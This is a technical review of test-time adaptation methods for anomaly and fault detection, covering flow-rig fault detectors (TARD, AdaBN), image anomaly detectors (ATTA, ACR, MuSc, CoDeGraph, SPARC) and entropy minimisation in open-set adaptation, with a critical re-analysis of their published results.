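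Other details of the module are also puzzling. It outputs only as many values as there are control variables, which is two on the first rig, but the correction has to cover 22 measurements. Its last step replaces negative numbers with zero, so the correction could raise a prediction but never lower it. The pump from the first section, whose pressure fell from 5.0 to 4.4 bar at a higher flow, would need a correction of −0.6. The working code probably differs from the description.

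To compute its score, TARD divides each sensor's absolute residual by that sensor's average value in the healthy target data, then adds the mean of these relative residuals to the largest of them. Adding the largest keeps the score high when only one sensor is bad. If one sensor out of 22 has a relative residual of 44% and the rest have none, the mean is only 2%, but the score is 46%.

TARD appears to smooth the score by taking the lowest value in a window of consecutive readings, so that only a sustained rise can trigger an alarm. (The printed formula puts a minimum in front of a sum, which leaves some doubt.) The threshold is a constant $\alpha$ times an average over the healthy target samples, presumably of their scores. Sun and Fink set $\alpha$ to 1.5 or 2 for the pumps and to 1 for both test rigs. At $\alpha = 1$ the threshold equals that average, which single healthy readings will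 often exceed, so nearly all the protection against false alarms comes from the smoothing.

### Batch statistics inside this autoencoder

Sun and Fink's encoder normalises after each of its three layers, and the decoder does not normalise at all. The first layer computes $Wx+b$, and AdaBN subtracts the batch average of that quantity:

$$(Wx+b)-(W\bar{x}+b)=W(x-\bar{x})$$

Suppose a fault adds the same offset $c$ to every reading in the batch. Then $x$ and $\bar{x}$ both rise by $c$, so $x - \bar{x}$ and everything computed from it, including the reconstruction, stay the same. But the measured value rises by $c$, so the residual contains the whole offset. The fault stays visible because this detector, unlike the one-sensor detector, scores the raw reading.

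The same algebra means AdaBN does not help with a harmless offset either. The pump's false alarms at 4.4 bar would continue, and AdaBN would remove even the partial extrapolation that a frozen network might provide. Faults that fill only part of a batch, or change how the sensors relate to each other, are harder to work out on paper, and AdaBN may well absorb them. But "inevitably" is too strong for the architecture Sun and Fink describe, unless their software also rescales each batch of raw data before scoring.

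TARD's own module has the same limitation. It cannot respond to a steady new flow rate that fills the whole batch, because adding a constant to $w$ throughout the batch leaves the correction unchanged. The frozen autoencoder has to handle that change, since it receives the flow rate as an input. The module can apply a fixed correction for the difference between the two machines, learned once from healthy data, and respond to variation within the batch. Much of TARD's benefit might therefore come from training on target samples, and little from adaptation during use. Running TARD with its statistics frozen would settle this, but Sun and Fink report no such run. Their "ablation study" compares complete methods under steady and changing conditions.

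### Nine faults at Cranfield

Both test rigs are configurations of a facility at Cranfield University in England that pushes air and water through a pipeline and up a riser about ten metres high. *Statistical process monitoring of a multiphase flow facility* (Ruiz Carcel, 2015) introduced the first data set as a benchmark with deliberately induced faults. The second data set, PRONTO, comes from a narrower pipe with an S-shaped riser. Because the rigs share a facility, their results are less independent than results from two separate plants would be.

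Sun and Fink compared TARD with the unadapted autoencoder, with AdaBN, and with a method based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD measures how far apart two sets of samples lie once a function $\varphi$ has mapped them into a space of features:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x^s_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(x^t_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x^s$ are source samples and $x^t$ are target samples. The method penalises this distance during training so that the network represents healthy data from the two machines similarly. It uses the same healthy target samples as TARD but does not adapt to the test batches, so it cannot learn from them to treat a fault as normal.

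For the first rig, the source data were three healthy recordings at varying flow rates. Each of six faults was a separate target, with 2,500 healthy samples for adaptation, or about 42 minutes at one reading a second. The table gives the F1 scores, and its last column shows the score of a trivial detector that raises an alarm at every reading. The second and last columns are based on the published start and end times of the faults.

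| Fault | Share of readings that are faulty | No adaptation | AdaBN | MMD | TARD | Alarm at every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air line blockage | 67% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Water line blockage | 54% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Top separator input blockage | 83% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Open direct bypass | 74% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
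| Slugging | 45% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Pressurisation of the 2-inch line | 64% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

AdaBN's F1 is within 0.07 of the unadapted detector's on every fault and is lower only for the water line. Most of these recordings contain an unbroken fault of at least 35 minutes, so if batch statistics readily absorbed faults in this network, the effect should have appeared here.

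TARD has the best or joint-best F1 in every row. But on three of the six faults it scores well below the trivial detector, because frequent alarms produce a high F1 when most readings are faulty.

For PRONTO, the source data were 3,000 healthy samples, and each of three faults had 500 healthy target samples for adaptation. *Multiphase flow facility case study technical report*, by Tan, Stief and colleagues, describes how the experimenters induced the faults by turning manual valves a few degrees at a time. For the leakage, they let air escape from the inlet pipe, and the flow in the riser became intermittent and finally water alone. For the blockage, they gradually closed a valve in the air line, and for the diverted flow, they opened a bypass around the horizontal pipe. The diversion was visible at the foot of the riser but not at the top. The table gives F1, with AUC in brackets.

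| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | MMD | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air leakage | 0.62 (0.78) | 0.36 (0.63) | 0.51 (0.74) | 0.76 (0.92) |
| Air blockage | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.88 (0.96) | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.94 (0.98) |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 (0.50) | 0.51 (0.62) | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.69 (0.78) |

The air leakage results are the study's best evidence for Sun and Fink's warning, while the diverted flow results, where AdaBN raises F1 from 0.11 to 0.51, are evidence against it. Leakage is also hard to detect without adaptation. In *Analytics of Heterogeneous Process Data*, Stief, Tan and colleagues applied a conventional statistical method to the same facility, with an ultrasonic sensor as an extra input, and trained it on healthy data from the same flow conditions as the faults. It flagged 43% of the leakage data, against 72% for the diverted flow and 99% for the blockage. The diverted flow was fairly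 easy to detect under those circumstances, which suggests that Sun and Fink's unadapted detector missed it because the conditions had changed, the problem adaptation is supposed to solve.

### Where the air-leakage alarms went

MMD's F1 on the air leakage also falls, from 0.62 to 0.51, although MMD adapted only to healthy samples. A method can evidently get worse on this fault without absorbing any fault data, so AdaBN's drop alone does not show that it absorbed the fault. Mao and colleagues later found that even updates restricted to data labelled normal can harm detection.

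The accuracy figures make it possible to look further. If $e$ is the share of all readings that a detector gets wrong and $t$ the share that are correct alarms, then $F_1 = 2t/(2t+e)$, which gives

$$t=\frac{F_1\,e}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Without adaptation, the detector was wrong on 19% of the leakage readings, and correct alarms made up about 15.5% of all readings. AdaBN was also wrong on 19%, but its correct alarms made up only 5.3%. Correct alarms fell by about two-thirds, and since the total number of errors did not change, false alarms must have fallen by a similar number. MMD was wrong on 26% of readings, and its correct alarms made up 13.5%. Most of its extra errors were false alarms.

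The two methods failed in different ways. AdaBN raised fewer alarms on both healthy and faulty data, as one would expect if it had lowered all the scores relative to the threshold. This pattern fits absorption better than the F1 scores alone do, but there is another possible explanation. The threshold is an average over the healthy target samples, and Sun and Fink presumably calculated it separately for each method. If discarding the average level of every batch makes AdaBN reconstruct healthy data less accurately, its threshold rises and both true and false alarms become rarer, even if the faulty residuals have not shrunk. A plot of the leakage scores with and without AdaBN, next to the two thresholds, would distinguish the explanations.

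The fall in AUC from 0.78 to 0.63 does not show that AdaBN ranks faulty readings any worse. A true AUROC is computed from the scores and does not depend on the threshold, but the published AUC values seem to come from the yes-or-no alarms, which do. With alarms alone, AUC is the average of recall and the share of healthy readings that raise no alarm. For the separator blockage under changing conditions, 79.4% of readings are faulty and MMD is wrong on 27%. If all those errors are missed faults, recall is 66% and the average is 0.83, exactly the printed AUC. The same calculation gives 0.74 for the unadapted detector and 0.88 for TARD, and both match. The leakage figures fit to within 0.04 if about a fifth of the readings are faulty. The lower AUC may therefore reflect the same shift of scores relative to the threshold as the lower F1.

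AdaBN's success on the diverted flow is also smaller than it first appears. As a share of all readings, correct alarms rose by about 16 percentage points and false alarms by about 17. Roughly a third of the readings are faulty, so a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would have scored an F1 of about 0.5, close to AdaBN's 0.51.

TARD comes out best on the leakage: it found more of the faulty readings than the unadapted detector, with about as many false alarms. On the first rig the picture is less flattering. For the air line blockage, its accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged about two-thirds of the faulty readings and nearly half of the healthy ones. The unadapted detector flagged 28% and 7%. TARD's AUC there is 0.61, the same as with no adaptation, so it raised more alarms without separating the two kinds of reading any better. For the water line it flagged some 60%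 of healthy readings. Sun and Fink conclude that TARD maintains a low false alarm rate, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. (The calculation assumes that they pooled the recordings for each fault and tested on whole recordings, as the separator figures suggest.)

### When a control variable carries the fault

TARD assumes that a change in the control variables reflects a new operating condition and not a fault. But the "control variables" on the first rig are readings from two flow meters. *Canonical Variate Analysis for Performance Degradation under Faulty Conditions*, by Ruiz-Cárcel, Lao and colleagues, explains that a controller on the air supply moves a valve according to the flow meter's reading. The set points, which the operator chooses, are separate signals.

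Suppose the set point is 120 cubic metres of air an hour and a partial blockage cuts the flow to 100. The controller opens the valve further until the meter reads 120 again. The control variable is then back to normal, and the fault shows up in the valve position and the pressure instead. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault detectors on a laboratory helicopter, notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault and makes it harder to detect. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) likewise describes a simulated chemical plant whose controllers hold some variables near their set points while the relations between inputs and outputs change substantially.

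TARD can handle this on the first rig, where the valve's position is one of the 22 measurements. It has less information on PRONTO. Tan and colleagues recorded how far the inlet valves were open, but Sun and Fink's list of variables leaves this out, so the detector has to rely on pressures and flows further along the pipe.

The problem gets worse once the valve is fully open and the blockage keeps growing. The flow then falls below 120 and the pressures fall with it, much as they would if the operator had asked for less air. An autoencoder that has seen healthy operation at many flow rates may reconstruct these readings well and raise no alarm. The set point is still 120, though, so simply comparing it with the measured flow would reveal the fault. Both data sets contain the set points, and Ruiz-Cárcel and colleagues used them as the inputs to their model of the rig.

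A faulty flow meter produces the opposite pattern. If the meter reads 10% too high, the controller reduces the flow until the reading is 120, and the true flow is about 109. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) derives the same behaviour for the current in a device that makes hydrogen, where only the measured value settles at the set point unless the controller allows for the sensor fault. TARD would receive an unchanged control variable alongside pressures that belong to a lower flow. That mismatch should raise the residuals if the error is large enough to stand out from the noise, so the split between the two groups of variables helps here. But TARD never scores the flow meter, and the alarm would point engineers towards the pressure sensors.

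None of the nine faults is a failed sensor. Ruiz-Cárcel and colleagues did test such a fault on the same facility, cutting the link between a pressure sensor and its valve to imitate a communication error or a stuck valve. Their method took at least 515 seconds to detect it. TARD would count that sensor as a measurement, so this fault would still not test the premise about control variables.

Sun, Fink and their co-authors chose control variables even more loosely in the pump study, where they put the pump's pressure head and shaft power in the control group. Both would change if the impeller wore down, so the adaptive module would receive signs of wear as if they were operating conditions. This did no visible harm because all the recorded faults were in the seals.

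### Admitted limits and later work

Sun and Fink name two weaknesses of TARD. The first is that the module adapts in the same way to every batch, whatever the size of the shift. They suggest retraining it when a significant shift appears, but someone would again have to confirm first that the machine is healthy. The second is that they set $\alpha$ by hand. They would like it to adjust automatically to the shift and to the operator's needs, but if the adjustment relied on unlabelled scores, a fault that raised the scores could also raise the threshold.

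Related work in 2026 has moved towards diagnosis, which means identifying the type of fault. *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions* (2026) starts from labelled examples of every fault category, recorded under several stable conditions, and then adapts to unlabelled data from new conditions. Labelled faults provide some information about what a model should not treat as normal. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) uses the operating conditions to guide selective adaptation.

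## When batch statistics help image detectors and when they hurt

On the flow rigs, a fault could fill one batch after another. Anomalies in images are often more isolated, such as a crate on one stretch of road or a scratch on one part out of fifty. Two image detectors from 2023 re-estimate batch statistics under these easier conditions. ATTA finds unknown objects in street scenes and updates its statistics only as far as the scene seems to have changed. ACR looks for the odd image in a batch and defines normal using only that batch's statistics.

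### Unknown objects in road scenes

A driving network typically labels every pixel of a camera image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A cow or a fallen rock may not belong to any of these classes, which makes it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An OOD detector scores each pixel by how unfamiliar it looks, but fog can raise the scores across the whole scene. In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) tried to undo this increase while still detecting unknown objects.

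ATTA works on one image at a time, so its "batch" is the set of positions within that image. At each normalisation layer, it compares the image's mean and variance with the stored ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It adds up the divergences over all layers to get $D$, and turns $D$ into a probability $p$ that the scene as a whole has shifted:

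$$p=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{D+a}{b}\right),\qquad \hat\mu = p\,\mu_{\text{image}}+(1-p)\,\mu_{\text{train}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ reflect how much the statistics vary among training images, and the variance follows the same mixing rule. The detector therefore uses almost entirely the stored statistics for an ordinary street scene, but mostly the image's own statistics for a foggy one.

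The next stage trains the network on its own output. ATTA fits two bell curves to the image's OOD scores, one for known and one for unknown pixels, and uses them to estimate each pixel's probability of being unknown. Pixels below 0.3 get the pseudo-label "known", pixels above 0.6 get "unknown", and ATTA ignores the rest. A single gradient step makes the network more confident about the classes of the pixels labeled known and raises the others' probability of being unknown. Pixels labeled unknown each get more weight because they are usually scarce. The step changes only the final classification block, and ATTA restores the original network before the next image.

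The fit produces two curves even when an image has no unknown object, so the method could label difficult but ordinary pixels as "unknown."

Gao and colleagues started from PEBAL, a leading detector at the time, with a network trained on the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. They used four sets of test images:

- Fishyscapes Static has 30 Cityscapes images with foreign objects pasted in, so the scenes themselves have not shifted.
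- A corrupted copy of the same images adds fog, blur and colour changes at random.
- Fishyscapes Lost & Found has 100 images of real obstacles, filmed in much the same way as Cityscapes.
- Road Anomaly has 60 images from the web, including mountain roads, snow and night scenes.

The table gives AUPRC, followed in brackets by the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels.

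| Test images | Scene shift | No adaptation | Statistics replaced | Tent | ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | None | 0.92 (1.5%) | 0.87 (2.3%) | 0.82 (4.1%) | 0.94 (1.2%) |
| Corrupted copy | Added | 0.57 (97.2%) | 0.82 (4.3%) | 0.81 (4.4%) | 0.87 (2.9%) |
| Lost & Found | Slight | 0.59 (4.8%) | 0.35 (29.4%) | 0.35 (29.5%) | 0.66 (4.5%) |
| Road Anomaly | Strong | 0.45 (44.6%) | 0.48 (59.4%) | 0.48 (60.0%) | 0.59 (33.6%) |

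Replacing the statistics unconditionally, as AdaBN does, greatly improved detection on the corrupted images but worsened it on the clean ones. Fog accounts for most of the improvement. When Gao and colleagues applied the corruptions separately, fog cut the unadapted detector's AUPRC to 0.02, whereas blur cut it only to 0.89. They also chose ATTA's settings on the corrupted copy, so the last two rows are a fairer test of ATTA.

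The worst damage was on Lost & Found. Unknown objects cover only a small part of those images, so absorption is unlikely to explain it. A single image is a poor sample of street scenes, and an image of mostly empty tarmac has unusual statistics even if it contains no unknown objects. Tent, which replaces the statistics and adds an entropy step, did about as badly, so most of its loss on Lost & Found probably comes from the statistics too.

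Mixing statistics accounts for most of ATTA's improvement on Road Anomaly. Mixing alone raised AUPRC from 0.45 to 0.56, and adding self-training raised it to 0.59. Self-training with fully replaced statistics reached only 0.49. ATTA also restores the network after each image. When Gao and colleagues let the updates accumulate instead, the share of normal pixels flagged rose from 34% to 51% or 68%, depending on the order of the images.

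ATTA's estimate of $p$ responds to any change in the statistics, including one caused by a fault. In the one-sensor example, a $6s$ fault produces a divergence of 0.03 if it affects 1% of the readings, 1.1 if it affects 10%, and 18 if it affects all of them. ATTA's rule would therefore adapt most strongly to a batch in which every reading is faulty. This is less of a problem in street scenes, because the unknown object usually covers a small part of the image.

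Newer network designs have reduced the need for ATTA's first stage. Gao and colleagues also tested a transformer, which has no batch statistics for that stage to replace. With a simple OOD score and no adaptation, it reached an AUPRC of 0.76 on Road Anomaly, well above PEBAL with ATTA. Self-training raised that to 0.85.

### When the batch defines normal

*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, also published in 2023, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, addresses a harder problem, in which the detector has no examples of what is normal for the new data. Its method, ACR (Adaptive Centered Representations), infers what is normal from the batch. For example, in a batch of goose images, a lion is the anomaly, even if the network was not trained on images of either animal.

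The simplest version is essentially the one-sensor detector with more dimensions. Its anomaly score is the squared length of the rescaled sample. It works poorly on raw images because photographs of the same subject, such as geese, do not cluster around an average photograph. ACR trains a network to produce features that cluster around their average.

The training data consist of many related groups, such as images of different animals. Each training batch takes 80% of its samples from one group and 20% from the others, and the training procedure knows which are the intruders. If $S_i$ is the squared distance of sample $i$ from a fixed centre, and $y_i$ is 1 for an intruder and 0 otherwise, the loss for a batch of $B$ samples is

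$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[(1-y_i)\,S_i+\frac{y_i}{S_i}\right]$$

Minimising the training loss pulls the majority of images in a batch towards the centre and pushes the anomalous ones away. A picture of a dog belongs near the centre in a batch of dogs but far from it in a batch of robins, so the network cannot succeed by memorising which pictures are normal. It has to use the rest of the batch, which it can do only through batch normalisation. When Li and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with methods that normalise each sample separately, AUROC on handwritten characters fell from 0.99 to 0.50.

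The network's weights stay fixed after training, but it recomputes its normalisation statistics on each new batch, which moves the majority of samples in each batch to the same centre. The following AUROC figures are for ACR with the loss above, at different contamination fractions.

| Test data | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with added noise | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.856 |
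| Handwritten digits | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.888 | – |
| Medical images of organs | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.763 | – |
| Network traffic, 2014–2015 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.591 |
| Computer programs, some malicious | 0.731 | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.664 |

AUROC declines slowly in every row. For a second version of ACR, built on a different detector, it fell only from 0.850 to 0.840 on the computer programs. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to noisier batch statistics at higher contamination.

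These figures measure ranking, but an alarm also needs a threshold. The image version ends in a batch-normalisation layer, so its maximum possible score falls as the share of anomalies in the batch rises, as it does for the one-sensor detector. AUROC could stay near 0.86 while the anomalies' scores fell below a threshold chosen when anomalies were rare.

The main experiments test contamination only up to 20%, but a test of very small batches reaches 33%. AUROC was 0.848 with one anomaly in a batch of 16 noisy photographs and 0.664 with one in a batch of three. Some of that drop must come from estimating a mean and variance from three images.

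Batch statistics can also hurt when most of the batch is normal. Li and colleagues detected anomalies using features from an ordinary image classifier that had not gone through their training. Switching the classifier from stored to batch statistics lowered AUROC from 0.756 to 0.625 on the noisy photographs, even though only 1% of the images were anomalous.

### What a majority means for a machine

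ACR assumes that normal samples are the majority in every batch. Li and colleagues swap which of two classes of handwritten characters is in the majority, and each time the majority class lands at the centre and the other lands far from it. A batch mostly from a broken machine would produce the same reversal as in the one-sensor detector, but here the reversal follows directly from the training objective.

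Their defence of the assumption is that a bad batch is extremely unlikely. If 5% of all samples are anomalous and a batch is an independent random draw of 60, the chance that anomalies make up at least half of it is below

$$e^{-2\times 60\times(0.5-0.05)^2}\approx 3\times10^{-11}$$

This is reasonable for unrelated images but not for consecutive readings from one machine. If the machine is faulty for 5% of the year in one unbroken stretch, about 5% of its batches contain only faulty readings. Larger batches lower the bound, but for the machine they help only if they include readings from before the fault began.

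Randomly mixing readings from a year would restore a majority of normal readings in each batch, but the alarm would come too late. Pooling readings from fifty similar machines could restore that majority immediately, if only a few of the machines were faulty and the healthy ones ran under comparable conditions.

### The same defect on a fifth of the parts

On MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product, ACR reached an image-level AUROC of 0.858. The later *SubspaceAD* (2026) reached 0.966, also without any reference images known to be normal. It fits a single PCA model to patch features from all the test images, extracted with a large pretrained network, so that rare defects reconstruct poorly.

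These newer detectors still need most of the data to be normal, which *AnomalyDINO* (2024) calls a necessary assumption for scoring from test samples alone. This requirement applies to patches rather than whole images, so many images can have a small defect as long as most patches are normal.

*MuSc* (2024) scores a patch by how closely it matches patches in the other test images. Normal patches have many close matches, while a random scratch has few. But a worn tool may leave the same mark on one part after another, and those marks match each other, which lowers their anomaly scores. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in brain scans, where similar anomalies in several scans lower one another's scores.

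Le-Gia and Ahn (2025) studied this in *On the Problem of Consistent Anomalies in Zero-Shot Industrial Anomaly Detection*, using three MVTec AD products with recurring defects. In the metal-nut test set, 23 nuts (about a fifth) are flipped over. The next table compares image-level AUROC on these three products with that on the other twelve. WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP compare each image with text descriptions and do not use the rest of the batch. CoDeGraph is Le-Gia and Ahn's method.

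| Method | Products with recurring defects | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | 0.876 | 0.928 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 0.813 | 0.941 |
| ACR | 0.733 | 0.882 |
| MuSc, closest 10% of images | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| MuSc, closest 30% of images | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| CoDeGraph | 0.985 | 0.983 |

ACR does much worse on the recurring defects, but so does AnomalyCLIP, which contaminated batches cannot affect, so the three products may be harder. The two MuSc rows are better evidence because they come from the same images. When MuSc averages a patch's distances to the closest 10% of images, all of those images can show other flipped nuts. At 30%, there are too few flipped nuts, so MuSc also has to compare the patch with correctly placed nuts, and the score rises.

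CoDeGraph ranks the other images by their distance from a patch. From the closest image to the farthest, the distance grows gradually for a normal patch but jumps for a recurring defect once there are no more images with similar defects. CoDeGraph links images that share patches with such a jump, finds unusually dense groups of these images, and removes the suspect patches from the comparison. In the three products, it removed 6.9% of all patches, including 74% of the recurring-defect patches that MuSc had scored too low.

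CoDeGraph detects the jump by comparing each close match with a reference match further down the list, by default at 30% of the images. When Le-Gia and Ahn moved the reference to 10%, the flipped nuts still had matches there and the advantage over MuSc disappeared. It also disappeared at 90%, because normal patches were running out of matches too. So the defect must appear in a smaller share of the images than the reference point, and the normal pattern must appear in a larger share. A defect on every part would never run out of matches. Le-Gia and Ahn also warn that a product with several normal versions, such as juice boxes with three kinds of juice, may look like one with recurring defects.

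### Statistics from images that someone has checked

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, used up to eight images from the new production lot that someone had verified as normal, instead of unlabelled batches. They also re-estimated batch statistics in three industrial detectors from eight such images, which shows how much the new statistics help when no faults are included.

Replacing the statistics helped little on images with new lighting or viewpoints. Using eight normal test images to compute the new statistics lowered average image-level AUROC by 0.005 and raised AU-PRO, a measure of how well a detector locates defects, by 0.021. With every normal test image, the changes were +0.004 and +0.023, so the small sample was not the main problem.

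Mixing the new statistics with the stored ones, the idea behind ATTA's first stage, did better under shift, with gains of 0.015 and 0.040. Without a deliberate shift, mixing raised AU-PRO by 0.017 and replacing the statistics lowered it by 0.013, although replacing them did slightly better on AUROC.

SPARC raised AUROC by 0.129 on the shifted images. At each position in the image, it finds the directions in which the features of the eight normal images differ from one another and removes those directions from the detector's input. If one of the eight images is defective, SPARC may treat part of the defect as harmless variation. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing up to four of the eight with defective images. The average AUROC gain stayed positive with three defective images, but defect localisation deteriorated sooner.

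SPARC removes only what varies between the eight images, so a defect that looked identical in all of them would mostly remain visible. Subtracting a batch mean would instead remove what the images share. But SPARC also keeps any harmless offset that all eight images share, and this can still cause false alarms.

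## Classifiers that grow confident about unknown classes

Most of the detectors so far measure how far an input lies from normal data. A classifier can instead signal an unfamiliar fault by giving none of its classes a high probability. For example, a network trained to tell a healthy machine from one with a leaking seal or a worn bearing has no class for a cracked shaft, but if all its class probabilities are low when a shaft cracks, the plant can send someone to look. Entropy minimisation, the gradient step in Tent, weakens this warning by making the network's predictions more confident.

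### One step of entropy minimisation

The last layer of a classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so even an input that belongs to no known class has all its probability shared out among them. Differentiating the entropy $H$ with respect to a score gives

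$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k\,(\ln p_k+H)$$

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a class gains if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and loses if it is below.

If a classifier gives an input probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, the entropy is about 0.673. The gradient for the first class is $-0.6\,(-0.511+0.673)\approx-0.097$, and for the second it is $-0.4\,(-0.916+0.673)\approx+0.097$. Descent therefore raises the score of the class that is already ahead and lowers the other. If applied directly to the scores, one step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, and six such steps would bring them to 0.93 and 0.07. The formula doesn't include the true class, so the same thing happens when the input belongs to neither class.

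With two classes, the gradient is zero for an even split and largest, at 0.22, when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82. It falls to 0.05 at a probability of 0.99. An unknown input that the network is fairly sure about, at 0.82, therefore produces more than twice the gradient of one at 0.6. Filters that discard only the most uncertain inputs can therefore keep the unknown inputs with the largest gradients.

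### How one update changes later inputs

Tent's step acts on the scores only through the normalisation layers, which every later input passes through too.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain that adaptation makes the network more confident mostly by lengthening its feature vectors, rather than by turning them towards the right class. The last layer calculates each class score by multiplying the length of the input's feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two. The weights stay fixed during adaptation, so only the features can change the score. In a test on corrupted images, the features of all inputs grew longer as adaptation went on, although the updates used only inputs that the method had judged to be known.

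Suppose adaptation makes the features three times as long, and all the scores triple. A known input with a probability of 0.9 for its leading class rises to 0.999, and an unknown input at 0.6 rises to 0.77. An alarm that triggers when confidence is below 0.75 would catch the unknown input before adaptation but miss it afterwards, even if no update had used an unknown input.

In this two-class example, the ranking of inputs by confidence stays the same, so AUROC does not change. AUROC falls only if confidence on unknown inputs rises relative to confidence on known ones. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found some sign of this when they put two batches of unknown images between successive batches of known ones. The average change in loss was −0.018 for unknown images and −0.004 for known images, though individual changes varied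 far more than that.

### Streams that are half unknown

*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test adaptation on a stream that mixes known and unknown classes, a setting it called open-set test-time adaptation. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10-C, which has ten known classes, such as cars and birds, with added noise, blur and weather effects. The other half was images of house numbers, the unknown classes, with the same corruptions.

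The frozen network misclassified 18.3% of the known images. After one pass through the 15 corruptions, Tent's error was 12.6% without house numbers in the stream and 27.8% with them. After 50 passes, it was 45.8% without them and 85.2% with them, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Long adaptation is evidently harmful even when every class is known, and unknown inputs make the harm much worse.

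Lee and colleagues' method, OSTTA, drops some samples before each update. It kept the error at 15.8% after 50 passes with house numbers. Re-estimating the batch statistics without a gradient step gave 15.7%. So OSTTA's filter kept Tent's gradient step from harming the network over those passes, but the step didn't lower the error below what re-estimation alone achieved. With a different adaptation method, SWR, the filter reduced the error only from 90.6% to 72.6%.

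These errors cover only the known images. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, also measured how well the adapted networks picked out the unknown ones. (A different Gao led the work on ATTA.) The paper's method, UniEnt, is an add-on for existing methods. The table shows it added to Tent, again with house numbers making up half of each batch. CIFAR-100-C has 100 known classes.

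| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.7% | 0.779 | 53.3% | 0.606 |
| Batch statistics only | 84.2% | 0.804 | 57.2% | 0.725 |
| Tent | 79.4% | 0.654 | 54.7% | 0.650 |
| OSTTA | 84.4% | 0.727 | 60.0% | 0.754 |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.923 | 59.1% | 0.893 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in Tent's entropy step, which lowered AUROC by 0.15 on CIFAR-10-C and by 0.07 on CIFAR-100-C. Tent still beat the frozen network on CIFAR-100-C because the new statistics raised AUROC by more than the entropy step lowered it.

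OSTTA classified CIFAR-10-C images from known classes better than the frozen network did, but it was worse at detecting images from unknown classes. Someone who checked only accuracy on known classes would have thought the adaptation had worked.

### Dropping samples before the update

OSTTA's filter relies on all samples updating the same parameters. Minimizing a sample's entropy raises the network's confidence on that sample, but the updates for other samples can lower it again. Lee and colleagues compared the gradients of samples that the network had assigned to the same class. The gradients of correctly classified samples pointed in similar directions, while those of misclassified samples often pointed elsewhere, so the majority tended to outweigh them. OSTTA therefore keeps a copy of the original network and drops a sample if the adapted network assigns the originally predicted class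 a lower probability than the original network did.

This rule selects inputs by how their confidence changes, regardless of how high it is. The update includes an unknown input whose confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but excludes one whose confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.98. An unknown input that resembles a known class may gain confidence along with that class and be included. If the feature vectors of all inputs grow longer, many other unknown inputs may be included too.

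Lee and colleagues also used the change in confidence to detect unknown inputs after 50 passes of Tent. This gave an AUROC of 0.835 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.508 when they used the highest probability. But they compared the house numbers only with known images that the network still classified correctly, which excluded the roughly 85% that Tent was misclassifying by then.

Filtering by entropy is simpler. SAR, a method designed for unstable streams, discards samples whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, then discards any remaining samples whose gradients look unstable. SoTTA keeps only samples whose highest probability is above a threshold. If the network classifies an unknown input with high confidence, the input passes both thresholds.

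Li and Shelhamer (Shelhamer also co-wrote Tent) measured how many house-number images each method's filter rejected. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy on known images with and without the filter, assuming that a rejected known image counts as an error.

| Method | What the filter uses | Unknown images rejected | Correctly classified known images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Entropy | 9% | 4% |
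| OSTTA | Fall in confidence | 53% | 39% |
| SoTTA | Highest probability | 68% | 29% |
| UniEnt | Similarity to known classes | 77% | 19% |

SAR let through 91% of the unknown images. OSTTA rejected more, but it also rejected known images almost as readily.

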